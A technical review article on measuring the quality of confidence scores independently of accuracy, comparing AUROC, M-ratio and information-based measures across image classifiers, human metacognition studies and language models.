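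| Data | ε = 7 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 83% | 80% | 65% |
| SVHN | 74% | 67% | 49% |
| GTSRB | 90% | 71% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29% | 14% | 0% |

These figures combine the effect of a private network's additional errors with that of any weakness in its score. We can separate the two if we know the accuracies. A classifier with accuracy a and a perfect score reaches a higher target accuracy A at a coverage of a/A. For example, a network with 80% accuracy could answer at most 84% of inputs at a target of 95%. If it answers only 50%, its lower accuracy accounts for 16 points of the lost coverage and imperfect ranking for the other 34. Some of those 34 points may be unavoidable, since some errors are unpredictable.

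### Pairs that differ in one respect

Galil and colleagues used matched pairs from their 523 ImageNet classifiers to study how training affects confidence scores. The classifiers in each pair had the same architecture and the same training except for one method. The methods were distillation, adversarial training, pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, and training with unlabelled or loosely labelled images.

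Distillation almost always raised AUROC, with the largest median improvement of the training methods. It also improved calibration the most. It helped even when the network being imitated had much worse AUROC and calibration than its student. In one set of experiments, the students were pruned versions of the network they imitated (copies with some parts removed), and they still outperformed it.

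Pairing removes the large differences between architectures that make the whole collection hard to interpret. It doesn't remove the influence of accuracy, because distillation may also change which images the classifier gets wrong. A gain in AUROC within a pair is therefore the total effect of distillation, which could come from a better confidence score or from errors that are easier to detect.

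The pairs also do not show whether distillation adds information about errors or only makes the softmax score reflect existing information better. Cattelan and Silva showed that replacing the softmax score with a post-hoc score greatly improves many networks without retraining. If the same change made the undistilled network match its distilled partner, retraining would not be needed to get the benefit. Checking this would require testing each pair with both scores, as Feng and colleagues did for the abstention methods.

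Some training methods have fewer pairs than others, so their medians are less reliable. The classifiers come from public repositories, whose descriptions may not record every difference in training. Comparing two downloaded networks also can't show how much the result would vary if both were retrained.

### An ensemble and a single larger network

Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, so comparing an ensemble with one member mixes the effect of higher accuracy with any improvement in the confidence scores. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) instead compared ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy.

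For the Brier score, an ensemble is certain to beat the average of its members. Averaging the class probabilities gives

Brier score of the ensemble = average Brier score of the members − variance,

where the variance measures how much the members' probabilities differ, summed over the classes. (The equation in the paper has the wrong sign.) Suppose there are two classes, and two networks give the true one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with an average of 0.26. The ensemble gives 0.7 and has a Brier score of 0.18, and the difference of 0.08 is the variance. The same would happen with any networks that disagree, so the improvement is no sign that ensembles have a special ability to recognise their errors.

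Abe and colleagues trained an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4. They also tested both on CIFAR10.1, a newer set of images collected by the same procedure. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 tend to do worse on this set.

| | Four ResNet-18 networks | One WideResNet-18-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 94.28% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR10.1 | 86.10% | 86.26% |
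| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | about 0.084 | about 0.084 |
| Brier score, CIFAR10.1 | about 0.210 | about 0.210 |

The two systems also improved on much the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues calculated how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The correlation between these gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1. Some correlation is inevitable, because both gains are large wherever the single ResNet-18 does badly. Abe and colleagues therefore compared this pattern with the patterns for two ensembles and for two single networks, and found no significant difference.

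Matching is rarely this exact. In a second comparison, an ensemble of VGG-11 networks had an accuracy of 93.44% and the single network had 94.32%. The ensemble made about 15% more errors, so the match was only approximate. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to perform as well as an ensemble isn't always easy.

They also used a method that needs no exact match. For hundreds of single networks and ensembles, they plotted performance on shifted images against performance on familiar ones. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for accuracy, log-likelihood and the Brier score. An ensemble's better results on shifted images were therefore about what one would expect from a single network that did equally well on familiar images. The exception was expected calibration error on CIFAR10.1, where some ensembles did better than the trend.

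These results weaken the case for choosing an ensemble for its confidence scores, but Abe and colleagues didn't measure how well the scores separate correct predictions from errors. The Brier score combines calibration with ranking, so two systems with the same accuracy and Brier score can still have different AUROCs. The single network also differs from the ensemble in architecture and size, and size can affect a confidence score in either direction. Comparing a matched network and ensemble is therefore a comparison of two practical options, and it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

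The better option can also depend on what else the comparison holds fixed, such as computing time or privacy. Rabanser and colleagues gave ensembles of five networks the same total privacy allowance as a single network, so each member had a much smaller share. Without privacy, the ensemble had a lower E-AURC on CIFAR-10 than the single network (0.007 against 0.019). With the strongest privacy, the ensemble's was higher (0.222 against 0.205). On SVHN with the same level of privacy, the ensemble could answer only 22% of images at the accuracy of its non-private counterpart, while the single network could answer 49%.

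## How do psychologists measure self-knowledge when people differ in skill?

Psychologists had the same problem with people long before it came up with classifiers. To measure metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, they typically ask people to answer a series of questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The researchers then check how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. People who answer well usually also seem to judge their answers well, and it is hard to tell how much of this is a separate ability.

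Kruger and Dunning famously claimed that incompetent people also can't notice their incompetence. In their experiments, the worst performers rated themselves furthest from their actual results. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that low skill would make people's confidence less informative even if nothing else were wrong with their self-knowledge. They add that a single overall self-rating can't separate general overconfidence from an inability to tell which of one's answers are right. Separating the two requires a rating for every answer.

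Answering the question is the type 1 task, and judging the answer is the type 2 task. The type 2 AUROC is the same metric as the AUROC of a classifier's confidence scores, with the person's ratings in place of the classifier's scores.

### Evidence, criterion and confidence

Signal detection theory is a model of how people make simple decisions. Suppose a person watches a cloud of dots and has to say whether it is drifting left or right. In the model, each cloud produces a single number in the person's mind, x, which represents the evidence. Left-drifting clouds produce numbers scattered around a low average, and right-drifting clouds produce numbers scattered around a higher one. The two sets of numbers follow overlapping bell curves of the same width, so the same x can come from either kind of cloud. The person answers "right" if x is above a threshold, called the criterion, and "left"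 otherwise.

The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). If d′ is 2, the averages are at −1 and 1. With the criterion halfway between them, at 0, the person is right 84% of the time.

Researchers can't observe x, but they can calculate d′ from the answers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here H is the share of right-drifting clouds that the person calls "right", F is the share of left-drifting clouds that the person calls "right", and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, so d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone with the same eyesight who prefers to say "right" might put the criterion at −1. H is then 0.98 and F is 0.50, and accuracy drops to 74%, but d′ is still 2. Psychologists therefore often use d′ instead of accuracy to measure skill.

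*Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) uses the same model for confidence. The further x is from the criterion, the more confident the person is. If d′ is 2, the criterion is 0, and the person reports high confidence whenever x is more than 1 from the criterion, they will report high confidence for 59% of their correct answers and 14% of their wrong ones.

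### Perfect self-observation on an easier task

If a person's confidence follows the distance from the criterion exactly, no evidence is lost between answering and rating. With the criterion halfway between the averages, the model then gives the following values.

| d′ | Accuracy | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Self-observation is perfect in every row, but AUROC still rises with skill. If d′ is 0, answers are correct only by chance, and nobody can tell the correct ones from the errors. As d′ grows, noise has to push x further to cause an error, so most of the few errors fall close to the criterion, where confidence is low. Most correct answers fall well away from it.

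The two-level example, by contrast, assumed that AUROC stays at 0.80 whatever the accuracy. For a person described by signal detection theory, an AUROC that stayed constant as accuracy rose would mean that self-observation was getting worse.

### How much skill would the ratings require?

Maniscalco and Lau proposed correcting for skill by expressing self-knowledge in the same units as skill. They calculate the d′ that an ideal self-observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings, and call it meta-d′. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives the M-ratio.

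For example, suppose a person with a d′ of 2 reports high confidence for 50% of their correct answers and 18% of their wrong ones. An ideal self-observer with the same d′ who was highly confident in 18% of their wrong answers would be highly confident in about 65% of their correct ones. The person's ratings are less informative and match those of an ideal self-observer with a d′ of 1.4, so meta-d′ is 1.4 and the M-ratio is 1.4/2 = 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this to mean that the person loses 30% of the evidence used for the decision when rating their confidence.

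An ideal self-observer with a d′ of 1.4 has an AUROC of 0.72. A less skilled person with a d′ of 1 and perfect self-observation has an AUROC of only 0.66, but an M-ratio of 1. AUROC and M-ratio therefore rank these two people in opposite orders. AUROC is the right metric for deciding whose confidence is the better guide to their errors, since the first person's ratings separate right from wrong answers better. The M-ratio measures how well each person uses the evidence they have.

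With a longer rating scale, software finds the meta-d′ that best fits all the possible cut-offs between low and high confidence. It fits the ratings for the two answers separately, because people may need more evidence to feel sure of one answer than of the other. In an example from Maniscalco and Lau, a person with a d′ of 2 reports high confidence in one answer when x is more than 1.5 from the criterion, but in the other when x is more than 0.76 away. High confidence still goes to 14% of wrong answers, but to 54% of correct ones instead of the 59% expected if both answers had the same standard. This would lower AUROC over all the answers but not meta-d′. Maniscalco and Lau leave open whether such uneven standards should count as poor self-knowledge.

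### Tests of the M-ratio

Another possible correction is to subtract d′ from meta-d′. An ideal self-observer then scores 0 at any skill level, but the score for random ratings still depends on skill. Someone who picks ratings at random has a meta-d′ of 0, so the difference is −1 if their d′ is 1 and −3 if it is 3. E-AURC has the same flaw. The M-ratio, like NAURC, gives constant scores to both ideal and random ratings. The M-ratio is 1 for ideal ratings and 0 for random ones.

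In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) also found that the M-ratio varies with accuracy when confidence ratings are moderately noisy. Simulated observers worked out the probability that they were right, and random noise then distorted their ratings. With the noise held at a moderate level, the M-ratio fell to zero as accuracy approached chance and declined slightly once accuracy rose above about 80%.

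Guggenmos then looked for the same pattern in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. The main analysis used 1,757 people who gave at least 400 answers and had a d′ above 0.5. To keep chance errors in d′ from creating a false correlation, Guggenmos measured skill on one half of each person's answers and the M-ratio on the other. On average, the M-ratio was 0.08 lower for each additional unit of d′. Since a typical M-ratio was about 0.8, people with a d′ of 2 had an M-ratio roughly 10% lower than people with a d′ of 1. This dependence on skill could mislead a large study looking for small effects, but it is much weaker than AUROC's. Some of it might reflect a real difference in self-knowledge, for instance if people who concentrate harder on the answer have less attention left for judging it.

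Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared each person's results on easier and harder versions of the same task instead of comparing different people. The comparison used three datasets with 970 participants. Only the stimuli differed between versions, so there was little reason to expect people's self-knowledge to change. The table lists some of the 17 measures tested. It gives the effect of an easier task in standard deviations, and its last column shows how well results from different days agreed in a fourth dataset, where 1 is perfect agreement.

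| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Agreement between days |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUROC | 2.29 | 0.73 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.71 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.47 |
| AUROC divided by its expected value | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.42 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Dividing worked better than subtracting, but both tended to overcorrect, making people's self-knowledge look slightly worse on the easier task. Dividing AUROC by the value expected of an ideal self-observer overcorrected more than the M-ratio. One likely reason is that random ratings have an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. The corrected value for a random rater is therefore 0.76 at a d′ of 1 and 0.56 at a d′ of 3.

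Meta-uncertainty comes from a more detailed model, in which people are unsure how noisy their own evidence is. It depended least on task difficulty, but it was also the least precise measure. Rahnev tested precision by corrupting a few percent of the ratings and comparing how much each measure changed with how much it normally fluctuates. This ratio was about the same for most measures, but only a little more than half as large for meta-uncertainty. Noise also makes any effect of difficulty look smaller in standard deviations, so some of meta-uncertainty's apparent advantage may come from imprecision.

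The corrected measures agree poorly from one day to the next, even with 400 answers a day. Raw AUROC looks more reliable, but Rahnev notes that this may be because AUROC depends heavily on skill, which is stable. The M-ratio also becomes erratic when d′ is small. An error of 0.1 in meta-d′ changes the M-ratio by 0.05 if d′ is 2, but by 0.5 if d′ is 0.2. Rahnev recommends a d′ above 1, which is about 69% accuracy. Guggenmos recommends about 80% accuracy and at least 400 answers per person. In Guggenmos's simulations with 60% accuracy and 250 answers, results from two sessions by the same people correlated at only 0.2.

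### Holding accuracy fixed by adjusting the difficulty

A researcher can adjust the task's difficulty for each person so that everyone is equally accurate, rather than correcting for skill afterwards. This is a form of accuracy alignment. The usual method is a staircase, which makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after every error. The difficulty settles where the probability of two correct answers in a row is one half, which is at an accuracy of √0.5, or about 71%.

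Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, show that the changing difficulty creates a bias of its own. They describe an extreme case in which half of the trials are impossible and half are trivial. Accuracy is 75%, and anyone can give low confidence to the impossible trials and high confidence to the trivial ones. Those ratings have an AUROC of 0.83. If all trials were equally hard and accuracy were again 75%, even an ideal self-observer would reach only about 0.71. (A set of test photographs is also a mixture of easy and hard cases, so a classifier's AUROC partly reflects how varied the photographs are.)

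Real staircases vary the difficulty much less, but the effect is still there. Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. Each person had seen one contrast level more often than any other, about 122 times on average. Compared with those trials alone, using all 500 trials left d′ unchanged but raised AUROC by 0.034 and the M-ratio by 0.178. (The description of the staircase in the paper's methods section has the directions reversed.)

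The bias was also larger for people whose staircase varied more, who tended to have the least informative ratings on the single contrast level. Mixing the levels therefore hides some of the real differences between people. Guggenmos gives the example of patients whose concentration fluctuates more than that of healthy volunteers. Their staircase would make larger adjustments, which could make their self-knowledge look better than it is. Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single level of difficulty, or analysing each level separately and averaging the results. But with a single level, people's accuracy will differ again, so the researcher still has to rely on the M-ratio.

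### A reported deficit in schizophrenia

Many studies have found that people with schizophrenia are worse at judging their own answers. They also tend to do worse on the tasks themselves, which might explain their poorer self-knowledge. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of metacognitive abilities in individuals with schizophrenia* (Rouy, Saliou and colleagues, 2021) combined 42 studies, with 1,425 patients and 1,256 healthy controls, to test this. It classed studies as controlling for performance if they equalised it with a staircase or used a measure such as the M-ratio.

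| Studies | Number | Difference between patients and controls, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42 | −0.57 | −0.72 to −0.43 |
| Performance not controlled | 35 | −0.63 | −0.78 to −0.49 |
| Performance controlled | 7 | −0.23 | −0.60 to 0.16 |

The deficit was clear only in the studies that did not control performance. Rouy and colleagues conclude that differences in performance inflated it, and they found strong evidence that it is smaller in controlled studies. But they did not show that it disappears. The seven controlled studies included only 179 of the patients, and the interval for those studies is compatible with either no deficit or one as large as in the other studies.

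The two groups of studies also used different tasks. Six of the seven controlled studies tested perception, while 26 of the 35 uncontrolled ones tested memory. Across all the studies, the deficit was more than twice as large for memory (−0.74) as for perception (−0.33). Part of the difference in the table may therefore come from the type of task.

A later experiment, *Confidence in visual detection, familiarity and recollection judgments is preserved in schizophrenia* (2023), tested the same people on a visual task and two memory tasks, adjusting for individual performance. The researchers expected a deficit in confidence judgments about recollection, but found evidence against a deficit in all three tasks. *Digital Assessment of Metacognition Across the Psychosis Continuum* (2026), a review of the wider literature, still describes the evidence as uncertain. Some of the studies it covers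 found that people with schizophrenia adjust their confidence less after being told whether they were right, which is a different aspect of self-knowledge.

### Lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, people sometimes guess the right answer. If they realise they are guessing, they report low confidence, and the lucky guess counts against their measured self-knowledge. In *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021) illustrate this with two students who take a ten-question test with four options per question. One student knows two of the answers, the other knows six, and both know exactly which ones they know.

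| | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 2 | 6 |
| Lucky guesses | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 3 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The AUROC values hold if each student is equally confident in all their guesses. Both have perfect self-knowledge, but the weaker student gets a lower AUROC because half of that student's correct answers are lucky guesses.

Guessing could explain why good students often seem to have better self-knowledge. In six datasets from multiple-choice mathematics tests, Vuorre and Metcalfe found that students with more correct answers also had more informative confidence ratings. They then simulated students who differed in knowledge but not in self-knowledge. In the simulations, guessing alone produced a relationship about as strong as the real one, which was not significantly stronger in any of the six datasets.

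They tested the explanation with 100 people and 120 trivia questions. For each question, a person was randomly assigned to type the answer or choose between two options. Choosing raised accuracy from 41% to 72% but lowered AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.69 (converted here from a related measure). Lucky guesses can explain nearly all of both changes. If people guess right on half the questions they could not have answered by typing, accuracy should rise to about 70%. If their confidence is also no higher for lucky guesses than for unlucky ones, AUROC should fall to about 0.70.

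The relationship between skill and self-knowledge was also clearly weaker when people typed their answers. Still, people may not guess completely at random. In the mathematics tests, when students reported the lowest confidence, the weakest third got 25% right, as expected from random guessing, but the strongest third got 40%. Signal detection theory allows for this kind of partial knowledge, and meta-d′ accounts for luck on two-choice tasks. But meta-d′ can't be calculated for typed answers, and the version that Vuorre and Metcalfe discuss doesn't work for tests with more than two options.

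### Why AUROC can move in either direction

AUROC rises with accuracy in signal detection theory, but it rises as accuracy falls in DenseNet-m, the imaginary network whose least confident correct predictions become errors. These results are compatible because accuracy changes for different reasons in the two cases. The table shows four ways of changing the accuracy of an ideal self-observer who starts with a d′ of 2.

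| Change | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.80 |
| Stronger evidence (d′ = 3) | 93% | 0.90 |
| Weaker evidence (d′ = 1.3) | 74% | 0.71 |
| The least confident correct answers become wrong | 74% | 0.92 |
| The least confident wrong answers become correct | 89% | 0.68 |

Stronger evidence changes the confidence ratings as well as the answers. It moves correct answers away from the criterion and leaves fewer errors far on the wrong side of it. In the last two rows, only the correctness labels change, and the ratings stay the same. The fourth row applies the DenseNet-m construction to a person. The last row reverses it and resembles lucky guessing, although real luck would also affect some higher-confidence errors.

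The third and fourth rows have the same accuracy, but their AUROCs are 0.71 and 0.92, so no formula that uses only accuracy could correct both. When a real classifier changes, its evidence may get stronger while some of its borderline predictions flip. A mixture of these effects would fit Galil and colleagues' finding that AUROC rises with accuracy in some families of image classifiers and falls in others.

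The M-ratio corrects for the first kind of change but exaggerates the second. In the fourth row, an accuracy of 74% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, but an ideal self-observer would need a d′ above 3 to reach an AUROC of 0.92. The M-ratio calculated from these two values would be more than 2, as if the person knew far more about their answers than the evidence allowed.

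## Do the corrections carry over to language models?

A language model writes its answer as free text, so researchers usually use a program or a second language model to check whether "I think it's Canberra, the capital" counts as "Canberra", and these checks are sometimes wrong. The confidence score can also come from the same text as the answer. Asking for a percentage, or taking a vote among several attempts, may change the answer as well as the score. The M-ratio also requires a choice between two fixed options, which most questions don't offer.

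### Scores that come with different answers

In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) compared confidence scores for a small Llama model on four question sets. One score is the probability the model gives to its whole answer. Another, CoCoA, combines this probability with how well the answer agrees with ten other sampled answers. Both rate an answer the model has already given. The researchers also asked the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, either once or in five attempts with a majority vote on the answer. The results below are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

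| Score | Answers tested | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one attempt | 988 | 65.1% | 0.548 |
| Stated confidence, vote among five | 468 | 78.1% | 0.736 |
| Probability of the answer | 500 | 69.0% | 0.838 |
| CoCoA | 500 | 68.0% | 0.786 |

Voting raises accuracy by 13 points and AUROC by 0.19, but we can't tell how much of the AUROC gain comes from having a different set of errors. The last two rows are easier to compare, although their scores don't rate exactly the same answers, since the number of correct answers differs by five out of 500. If only those five went from right to wrong, AUROC could fall by at most about 0.03, so they can't explain the whole gap of 0.05.

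Hobelsberger and colleagues discarded outputs that their software couldn't parse, which is the main reason the vote has only 468 answers instead of 500. If the missing 32 had all counted as errors, the vote's accuracy would have been 73%.

Cook and Song (2026) keep such outputs in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, counting an answer their software can't parse as wrong and a missing or unreadable confidence as 100%. They tested eleven models on five text-classification tasks with between 3 and 151 labels. The table gives averages over nine of the models.

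| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, no confidence | 72.4% | 0.500 | 0.276 |
| Letter standing for the label, no confidence | 67.1% | 0.500 | 0.329 |
| Label, then the probability that the model calls it true | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Label, then a stated percentage | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Label, then confidence in words | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Probabilities of the full labels | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 |
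| Probabilities of the letters | 68.3% | 0.766 | 0.247 |

Every prediction in the first two rows has a confidence of 100%, so ECE equals the error rate, and the 0.053 difference between them is entirely due to accuracy. The first and third rows use the same answers, so the gain in AUROC between them must come from the score. The last row has the highest AUROC, but its accuracy is four points lower than that of the row above. Cook and Song conclude that replacing labels with letters preserves the ability to separate right from wrong answers. That holds for each system judged on its own errors, but some of the additional errors may be easy to detect.

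When the model chooses among full labels, even a change in how the score is computed can change its answers, because the label with the best score becomes the prediction. In one format Cook and Song tested, dividing each label's log-probability by its length reduced accuracy from 71.3% to 68.1%.

The treatment of unreadable outputs can change AUROC substantially. The 90% classifier in the two-level example has 900 right and 100 wrong predictions and an AUROC of 0.80. If it also produced 20 outputs that the software couldn't parse, dropping them would leave AUROC at 0.80. Counting them as wrong with full confidence would rank them above every correct prediction and lower AUROC to 0.67, while counting them as wrong with zero confidence would raise it to 0.83. The effect is probably small for the better models in Cook and Song's study, since the Gemma 4 models failed on at most 0.22% of inputs,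 but smaller models generally failed more often.

### The same answer after a different prompt

Storing the answers and their correctness labels removes the effect of accuracy, as it does for image classifiers. But a language model's score can still depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed each answer, the confidence the model stated for it and its correctness label. They computed the average probability of the words in the answer after two prompts. One was the bare question, and the other was the prompt that had originally produced the answer and had also asked for the model's confidence.

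Across five models and four sets of questions, the probability score had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence didn't change, so its AUROC was 0.702 in both comparisons. A researcher could therefore report either score as better, with the same answers and errors. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better score changed with the prompt, and the confidence intervals supported a clear winner each time.

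Kim and Kang recommend the original prompt when a model scores its own answers to decide whether to give them. They traced most of the difference to the instruction rather than to the request for confidence. When the alternative prompt only asked for a short guess, the average change in the AUROC gap was 0.050 instead of 0.189.

### Two-way tasks for three language models

The M-ratio can be used if a task has two possible answers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three such tasks to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been removed from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

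| Task | Model | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.874 | 0.86 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.805 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.852 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.726 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.629 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.668 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.772 | 0.83 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.565 | 0.71 |
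| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.546 | 0.69 |

GPT-5's AUROC ranges from 0.73 to 0.87 across tasks, but its M-ratio hardly varies. By this measure, GPT-5 uses about 85% of the available evidence in every task, and its confidence is less informative in some tasks because the evidence is weaker. Across all nine rows, AUROC and d′ have a rank correlation of 0.9.

AUROC and the M-ratio can also rank two systems in opposite orders. DeepSeek judging sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral distinguishing speech from writing (0.805 against 0.668), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). In the task with the missing "the", GPT-5 is far ahead in AUROC, but its lead in M-ratio is too uncertain for Servajean and Servajean to call practically important.

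The low AUROCs reflect the models' limited use of the rating scale as well as their skill. DeepSeek's meta-d′ in the last task is 0.89. An ideal self-observer with that value would have an AUROC of about 0.64 on a fine rating scale, but DeepSeek's is only 0.565. The models used the whole five-point scale only for sentiment. In the other tasks, many right and wrong answers have the same rating, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5.

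The M-ratios may also be somewhat too high, because the sentences surely vary in difficulty, and Rahnev and Fleming showed that mixing easy and hard trials raises the M-ratio in people. A value of 0.90 is therefore not enough to conclude that Mistral loses only a tenth of its evidence.

Another way to get a two-way choice is to rewrite the questions. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025. It turns multiple-choice questions into questions with two options, asks for a confidence in each answer, and divides a measure of failure prediction by a measure of task skill, much like the M-ratio. The result applies only to choosing between two given options, and a model that judges those choices well may be worse at judging answers it has to produce itself.

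### Why the M-ratio fails on open questions

In a two-way task, d′ comes from the answers to two kinds of stimulus, such as positive and negative sentences. Meta-d′ comes from the confidence ratings, so the ratio of the two can be informative.

A question like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no second kind of stimulus. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) at first dealt with this by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus and confidence as the response. But d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness. The two-level score, which is high on 80% of right and 20% of wrong answers, gives z(0.8) − z(0.2) = 1.68 for both, so the ratio is 1. A much worse score, high on 60% of right and 40% of wrong answers, gives 0.51 for both, and the ratio is still 1.

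Real scores have more than two levels, so the fitted ratio can move away from 1. Cacioli found that the remaining differences between models closely tracked how widely their scores were spread for right answers compared with wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.95). Cacioli withdrew the M-ratio results because these differences reflected the shape of the score distributions, not how efficiently a model used its evidence.

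The same problem affects *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which tested whether the scale on which a model states its confidence affects how informative that confidence is, using general-knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions. Models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly repeated a few round ones. For each of six models, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of responses. With a scale from 0 to 20, the M-ratio rose for all six and for a seventh, smaller model. For example, it rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B.

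Dai and Wang calculate d′ and meta-d′ the same way, from the share of right and wrong answers whose confidence exceeds a cutoff, and change only the cutoffs. Dividing each model's published meta-d′ by its M-ratio gives an implied d′ between 1.9 and 2.0 for all six models on the usual scale, although their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. In an unbiased two-way task, those accuracies would correspond to a d′ between about 0.9 and 1.8. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ therefore barely changes how the models compare, and it can't have corrected for their skill.

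The advice about the scale may still be right, because it depends on comparing each model with itself, accuracy stayed about the same, and meta-d′ before the division also improved for every model. But these results show only that confidence separated right from wrong answers better at the chosen cutoffs.

### Information about correctness

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory that Dayan proposed in 2023. It needs no two-way choice and no assumption about bell curves:

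normalized information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H is the entropy of correctness, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before one sees its score. For accuracy a, H = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). I is how much seeing the score reduces this uncertainty on average. The ratio I/H is 0 if the score gives no information about whether the answer is right and 1 if it always reveals this.

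In the two-level example, the entropy is 0.47 bits at 90% accuracy and 0.97 bits at 60%. Knowing whether the score is high or low reduces the entropy to 0.36 and 0.70 bits, respectively, so the score removes 0.10 bits in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

| Accuracy | AUROC | Normalized information |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
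| 30% | 0.80 | 0.27 |

Like NAURC and the normalised resolution from the Brier score, this ratio fixes the two ends of the scale but still varies with accuracy in between. It varies much less than normalised resolution, which doubles between 90% and 60% accuracy in the same example. The ratio hardly changes between 50% and 60% accuracy, so the problem is minor for models that all get roughly half the questions right.

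Cacioli applied it to four such models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, which control how random the answers are, for a total of 224,000 trials. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the words in the answer. In both sets of questions, the models ranked in the same order by normalized information as by AUROC.

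Cacioli also reports that normalized information predicts the benefit of abstaining. When the models answered only the half of the questions with the highest confidence scores, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base version of Llama, from 58.4% to 82.8% for the version trained to follow instructions, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. Ranking the four models by this gain gives the same order as ranking them by normalized information. Cacioli argues that accuracy matters less here because the gain is measured within each model.

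But accuracy limits the possible gain. With a perfect confidence score, basic Llama could have gained 47.8 points and Gemma 37.3. Instruction-trained Llama achieved 59% of its possible gain, basic Llama 55%, and Gemma 47%. Gemma still does worst of the three, but the perfect agreement with normalized information depends on how one measures the benefit.

### A grader that rejected correct answers

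The second version of Cacioli's study reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, with a rank correlation of −1.00. The program that graded the answers caused most of this pattern. It accepted only answers that matched an entry on a list of correct answers exactly or almost exactly, so it often rejected a correct name inside a longer sentence. A check against 1,200 human judgments showed that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

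For the third version, Cacioli also counted a response as correct if it contained a listed answer. This raised agreement with human graders from 0.76 to 0.86, and only 1.4% of wrong answers were marked correct. The table shows the results for TriviaQA questions before and after the change.

| Model | Accuracy, before | After | Normalized information, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
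| Mistral | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Llama, basic | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Llama, instruction-trained | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 | 0.831 | 0.833 |
| Gemma | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.747 | 0.760 |

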